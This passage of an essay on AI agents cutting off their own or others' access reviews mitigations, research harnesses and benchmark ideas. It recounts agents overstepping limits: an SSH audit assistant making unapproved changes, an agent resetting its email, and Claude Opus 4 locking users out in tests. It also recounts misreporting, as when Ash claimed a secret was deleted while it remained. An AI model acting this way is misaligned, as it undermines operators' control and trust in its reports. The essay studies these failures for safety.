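The easiest response is to reorder the steps. This works when the operator would have access in the final state but lose it in an intermediate one. She can add the rule that accepts SSH before changing the firewall's default policy, or install a new key and confirm that it works before deleting the old one.

Reordering can't help the agent that wants to isolate auth-1, because the lockout comes from the final state. The agent could use a narrower rule that lets the firewall keep connecting to auth-1, so that logins still work. But that would leave the suspected intruder a connection to the firewall, and an intruder who controls the login service might be able to log in as an administrator. A narrower rule therefore seems worse here than finding another way for the agent to access the firewall.

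The agent could instead ask an engineer to give its console account permission to change the firewall, then repeat the test with the comment. If the write succeeds, the agent has one path that doesn't depend on auth-1. Somebody should remove the extra permission after the incident, but only after checking again for a lockout, because the agent may still be relying on the console.

A timed rollback can protect the agent even if it has no surviving path. The agent could schedule the firewall to delete the new rule at 14:30 unless told otherwise. If the agent then failed to cancel the job, the rollback would reconnect the intruder. The agent's old token works until 14:40, so before then it could open a new SSH connection and wrongly conclude that the rule hadn't locked it out. To test a fresh login, it has to request a new token, and that request would fail if auth-1 were unreachable. The agent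 could then leave the timer running, or delete the rule while the old token still worked.

An operator with many similar machines can try the change on one first. This catches mistakes such as a mistyped port, as long as she waits for delayed effects before changing the rest. The test is less reliable when the danger comes from all the machines changing together, as when Facebook's sites all withdrew their DNS routes at once. An engineer who locks herself out of one router during a test may also be able to get back in through its neighbours, which won't be possible once she has changed those too.

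If none of this leaves a tested way back, the agent should hand the action over to someone who has one. For auth-1, that could be an engineer whose console account can change the firewall. The agent should send her the proposed rule, the reason for it, the exact steps to undo it and the paths it has ruled out. She should test her own access before adding the rule, since her account may have the same problem as the agent's.

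The agent must ask the engineer before it acts, and it should wait for a reply. If the company's chat system also uses auth-1 for logins, staff may be unable to read any message sent after the rule takes effect. The agent and the engineer should also agree beforehand on a phone number that works without the company's network.

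## What have AI agents done to their own access?

The agent in the auth-1 example is invented. There are few published accounts of real agents cutting off their own access, and they range from a research paper with chat logs to a software company's retelling of a forum thread. It is often hard to tell from these accounts whether the agent could have restored its access, and so whether the action was self-locking.

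### A server audit that ended remote login

A developer asked an AI assistant to audit a rented server and report on its SSH configuration and performance. According to rentierdigital's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, the developer's undated blog post, the assistant listed seven findings. The developer approved two changes: switching off X11 forwarding, which shows a server's windows on the user's own screen, and stopping Ollama, a program for running language models that was using up the memory. Within thirty seconds, the assistant had taken these steps:

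| Step | What the assistant did | Effect on logins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed the setting that let root, the most powerful account, log in | Bars root from SSH |
| 2 | Emptied root's list of accepted keys | Root's keys stop working |
| 3 | Limited login attempts to three per connection | Little |
| 4 | Set a 30-second limit for logging in, inside a block of settings for one user | Stops the SSH service from starting, because the setting isn't allowed there |
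| 5 | Added a list of two permitted users after the start of the same block | Applies to that one user only |
| 6 | Gave another account a shell that refuses logins | That account can't log in |
| 7 | Restarted SSH | The old service stops and the new one fails to start |

The new SSH settings did not take effect until step 7. The developer's next connection failed with "Connection refused", which is consistent with the login service not running. If the assistant had run `sshd -t` before restarting, it would have found the misplaced setting while the developer could still log in.

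Repairing the file and restarting the service brought SSH back, so the changes to root's login were probably not what locked the developer out. But someone who always logged in as root would still have been locked out even after this repair.

The developer took about two hours to get back in. A private network connection to the server led to the same dead SSH service. An automation program on the server could still read the faulty file but didn't have permission to repair it. The provider's console eventually worked, but at first a keyboard mismatch garbled everything the developer typed. The developer blamed an hour of the delay on never having tested the console.

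The assistant kept working, apparently because it ran on the developer's computer, and it helped with the repair. It could not have opened the console alone, because the developer had to switch the console on and set a password. The assistant therefore could not have undone step 7 by itself, though the developer still had a slow way in.

This is one person's account, without logs, and its numbers don't quite add up. Neither approved change is among the seven steps, yet the developer reports that both were in place at the end, so the assistant presumably took at least nine steps, seven of them without approval. The technical details do match how SSH behaves, which makes the story believable.

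The developer says the assistant treated a request for an audit as a request for repairs and kept going until no findings remained. That fits, but one run can't rule out that the assistant simply misread the reply, which never said to make "only" those two changes. The developer then wrote a standing instruction that forbids the assistant to modify SSH directly, and expects no repeat. That confidence seems misplaced, because the assistant had just gone beyond what the developer approved and, as far as the post shows, kept the permissions that let it do so.

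### An agent that deleted its own email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine, unrestricted command-line access, a chat account and usually an email account.

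One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the secret. She was not Ash's owner, the person who had set it up and controlled its machine. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then deleted its email setup from its own machine and lost access to its mail.

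According to Shapira and colleagues' detailed report, Ash deleted only its local set-up. Its owner could still see the password email in the mailbox at the email provider, although Ash had told the researcher that the secret was gone. The project's website (Bau Lab, 2026) describes an agent that "destroyed its own mail server". The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email nuked its own mail client* is more accurate, describing an agent that "had just cut off its own access".

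The reset could be undone, since the owner reinstalled the email software by hand. Ash may have been able to do the same because it still had its command line and chat connection, but there is no report of anyone asking it to try. Agents in the study occasionally set up email by themselves over several hours, but connecting these accounts took a lot of human help. The reset was therefore at least a partial lockout, but it is unclear whether it removed the access Ash needed to undo it.

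Ash asked for confirmation twice, but from someone who would not have to repair the damage. That job fell to the owner, who learned of the reset afterwards and wrote, "You broke my toy". An agent that asks before a risky change should ask whoever would have to restore its access.

The evidence is better than for the server audit, because the researchers recorded the conversations and the owner checked the mailbox. It can't show how often agents do this, since Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual examples of failure under pressure.

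Ash also agreed to leave its chat server after another researcher pressed it over a real breach of privacy. According to the case summary, Ash removed itself and stopped answering other people. According to the fuller description, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying whenever someone new wrote to it. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash, and it agreed to stay. Nothing needed to be undone because Ash had only promised to leave and hadn't changed any settings.

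In a third case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted years of files from a Mac and could then no longer "talk to its own backend", according to a developer's forum thread retold in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Logging in again might have reconnected it, but the files were permanently lost. This is weak evidence, because Docker is retelling someone else's story and sells software that isolates programs from the machines they run on.

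### Agents that lock out other people

In 2025 Anthropic reported a different kind of lockout in tests of its model Claude Opus 4. When testers staged serious wrongdoing by the model's users and urged it to act boldly, it sometimes locked those users out of systems it could control. The model keeps its own access and could reverse the change, so the action isn't self-locking. The users need a way in that the model has no permission to alter.

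An agent can do the same thing even when it has no conflict with its users. The assistant in the server audit disabled root login over SSH and removed another account's ability to log in, apparently just to tidy up. A colleague of the developer who relied on either account would have been locked out even if the SSH file had contained no errors. The assistant could have disabled an emergency account on the same server for the same reason.

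### What differs from a person at a keyboard

An agent can make changes before anyone has time to object. The developer had thirty seconds to notice that the audit assistant was doing more than it should. An engineer typing the same seven changes would have needed several minutes and might have stopped to test between them.

Where an agent runs also matters. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on the machines they managed, but their language models ran on other companies' computers. If one of them had blocked its machine's outgoing traffic, it would have lost its model, email and chat at once. OpenClaw would have kept running but could not have chosen another step or told anyone what had happened, whereas a person whose terminal freezes still remembers what she last typed and can phone someone.

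An agent that doesn't save notes loses the record of its change when its session ends, so a new session may not know what needs undoing. Ash could summarise the previous day when its owner asked because OpenClaw saves notes to files. Before changing anything that might cut off its own access, an agent should leave the undo commands where a person can find them.

Agents may also depend on unreliable schedulers. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes or run a task at a set time, so an agent could use it to schedule a rollback. Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often failed to run during their study, so a rollback meant to restore a firewall might never have happened. The operating system's own scheduler is safer because it runs without OpenClaw or the language model.

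The evidence is mixed on whether agents habitually fix everything they find. The audit assistant did, but Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents acted without instructions, even when their owners had told them to take initiative. Those agents overstepped in other ways, though. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, it started two scripts that would run forever and reported that the job was done. How far an agent oversteps probably depends on its model, the software around it and the wording of the request.

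An agent can also fail to notice that its own action has caused a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for an answer. It still had the access to change the name back but never did, behaving much as a locked-out agent would.

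Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty state. A language model annotated the runs, most of which involved answering questions, not managing servers. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent that sees a failed login will work out that it caused the failure.

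### Does the undo still run after the agent is cut off?

Several research systems build a way to undo an agent's actions into the software around it. This helps in a lockout only if the agent can't control the undo mechanism and the mechanism has its own route to whatever needs repair. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested a simple form of this by keeping backups of an agent's memory, instructions and configuration where the agent's own account could not change them. The backups repaired all the damage they tested, but how to choose which backup to trust remained unsolved.

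*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) presents a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services. Under their safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, the system undoes any attempted repair that makes matters worse and tries something else. This lets the agents experiment, and *STRATUS* reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of leading earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench.

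Those success rates don't measure whether this design can recover from a lockout. One of the agents handles the undo. If it reaches the cluster (a group of machines managed as one) through the same control interface as the agent that made the change, cutting off that interface stops both. Losing the connection to the language model would also stop both if the undo agent needs the model to act. The system would also have to recognise the lockout as a regression. It checks alerts, system health and whether its workloads run, and all of these can look fine while nobody can log in.

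Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, gives agents less freedom. His agents can't issue ordinary commands to the system they are repairing. They can only propose plans built from seven actions:

- restart a service
- divert traffic from it
- restore that traffic
- cut off an unstable dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- change the number of copies running
- return to an earlier configuration

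A small trusted program, called a microkernel, checks each plan and carries it out. It blocks anything irreversible unless a person authorises it. Before running a plan, it opens a journal on disk so that if it crashes, it can restart and either finish or reverse the plan.

Bindschaedler compared three arrangements. He counted an action as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10 percent for more than 30 seconds.

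| What the agents could use | Harmful in simulation | Harmful on a live test system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administration commands | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| The seven actions, with a second agent reviewing plans | 4 of 100 | 0 of 60 |

Even with zero in 30, he calculates that the true rate could be as high as 12 percent, and the live tests used only two demonstration applications on one cluster. But the gap between 27 and 0 is large enough to show that restricting the actions prevented a great deal of the kind of harm he measured.

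Lockouts mostly cause a different kind of harm from the one the test measures. If an agent cut off a login service that only engineers used, customers' response times would not change, and the test would record no harm. The microkernel can undo a plan without the agent, which is useful if the agent loses its connection halfway through. But it does so only when an action fails or a plan aborts, and an action that succeeds and locks everyone out counts as complete. If an undo partly fails, the microkernel alerts human operators, who may be among those locked out.

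The microkernel also uses records of recent requests to infer which services depend on one another. Bindschaedler found that only 46 percent of the connections were visible when half the requests were recorded. An emergency login that engineers use once a year would probably be missing even from a complete record of a normal week.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a general system for running agents, built at Amazon. They sort an agent's tools by what the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests, could undo:

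| Undo level | What the harness can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing to undo | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Restore what was there | Editing a file in the agent's workspace |
| Agent-reversible | Restore the agent's own state, though others may have seen the effect | Committing code to a branch |
| Irreversible | Nothing | Running a shell command |

The agent can use the tools at the top of this table without asking. It can also use some irreversible tools without asking if a person has limited their reach beforehand, such as by letting it send code to only one named repository, so some of its unreviewed actions can't be undone.

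Before a file edit, the L3M harness saves the old contents and records them in a journal that the agent can't rewrite. If something kills the session, the next one closes whatever it left open. If the agent lost its model connection, the harness would still have the old files, and somebody at the machine could restore them. But restoring them seems to require a request, whereas a timed rollback runs without one.

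The harness also can't reverse a command that has already run or anything that has left the machine. Changing a server's firewall would normally need an unrestricted shell command, so L3M tries to prevent a lockout beforehand. The agent has no unrestricted shell unless a person grants it one, and by default a second model reviews every command. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides, and an unattended session rejects the command by default. But the reviewer gets only the command, its arguments and the agent's reason for it, so it could easily miss that the agent's own login depends on what the command changes.

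L3M deals better with agents that break their own set-up. A person or a supervising agent writes each agent's permissions. Without the unrestricted shell, an agent can't change them, so it can't give itself more power or accidentally revoke access it needs. It can write rules for handling incoming messages, but if the harness rejects the file that contains them, ordinary messages go straight to the model, so a faulty file shouldn't stop the agent from receiving them. Ash, by contrast, could modify any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

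A restored agent may make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy. After a timed rollback reopens a port, for example, an agent that still regards the open port as a fault may close it again. The rollback system should tell the agent that the rollback happened and why, and should probably prevent it from repeating the change without a person's approval.

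*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and credentials between tasks. It found that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on recovering from mistakes in it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey is about stored information, so it doesn't show how many agents could undo a firewall rule. But an agent that can't restore its credentials or permissions may have no way to reach the firewall.

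### What a lockout test would contain

No benchmark appears to be devoted to self-lockout. *SREGym* (2026) sets up live infrastructure failures for agents to repair, and *InfraBench* (2026) evaluates infrastructure agents across system layers and levels of risk. A test for self-lockout could use the same kind of environment if the agent's own access ran through machines it could change. In many experiments, the test software would otherwise give the agent a connection that none of its actions could break.

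Each scenario would need a fault whose obvious repair cuts the agent off, and another repair that doesn't. The agent might have to close an exposed port that it is using, or replace a leaked key that is its only login. In a harder version, it would have to isolate the machine that issues its tokens while its current token still works. In another, it could have to correct its own configuration file, where a mistake would stop it from restarting.

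The examiner should end the agent's session after the repair, wait for any delayed effects, and start a new session with the same credentials. The examiner then asks the agent to reverse its change and watches through a separate console that the agent can't access. An agent's claim that it still has access wouldn't count as evidence, since an agent named Ash reported deleting an email that was still there.

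| Fault repaired? | New session can reverse the change? | Ordinary repair test | Lockout test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Yes | No | Pass | Fail |
| No | Yes | Fail | Fail, but recoverable |
| No | No | Fail | Fail, and locked out |

Existing scores can hide the case in the second row, because a single step can both repair the fault and cut off the access the agent would need to undo the repair.

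The test would also need harmless versions of each scenario, in which the agent has a second working access route and should go ahead with the repair. Otherwise an agent could pass every scenario by always avoiding the obvious repair, without ever checking its own access. POLAR's tests showed how much useful work a cautious program can block.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark that could be adapted to test for lockouts. Its 20 scenarios cover cloud recovery, identity and network validation, among other jobs. An agent takes over another agent's unfinished task, along with a proposed next action. It can inspect the situation with two read-only tools, and then either carry out a harmful action or choose a safe one. In a lockout version, the first tool could show a request to delete an old key, and the second could show that the agent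 is logged in with that key.

That format would test whether an agent connects two facts that it can easily find, but not whether it looks for a dependency that nobody has pointed out. Cloudflare's engineers missed a dependency of this kind, their repair tool's reliance on R2. RogueHandoff-20 also gives no credit for dry runs and previews, which it records as attempts that leave the scenario unresolved. A lockout test should reward them, since the audit assistant should have run `sshd -t` before a restart.

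Lockouts may be so rare that measuring how often they happen takes many runs. An agent that locks itself out in 1 percent of risky repairs has a 74 percent chance ($0.99^{30}$) of completing 30 of them without a lockout. A tester would need about 300 runs without a lockout to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. Those runs would have to cover different kinds of access path, because an agent that reliably keeps port 22 open may still delete its own SSH key.
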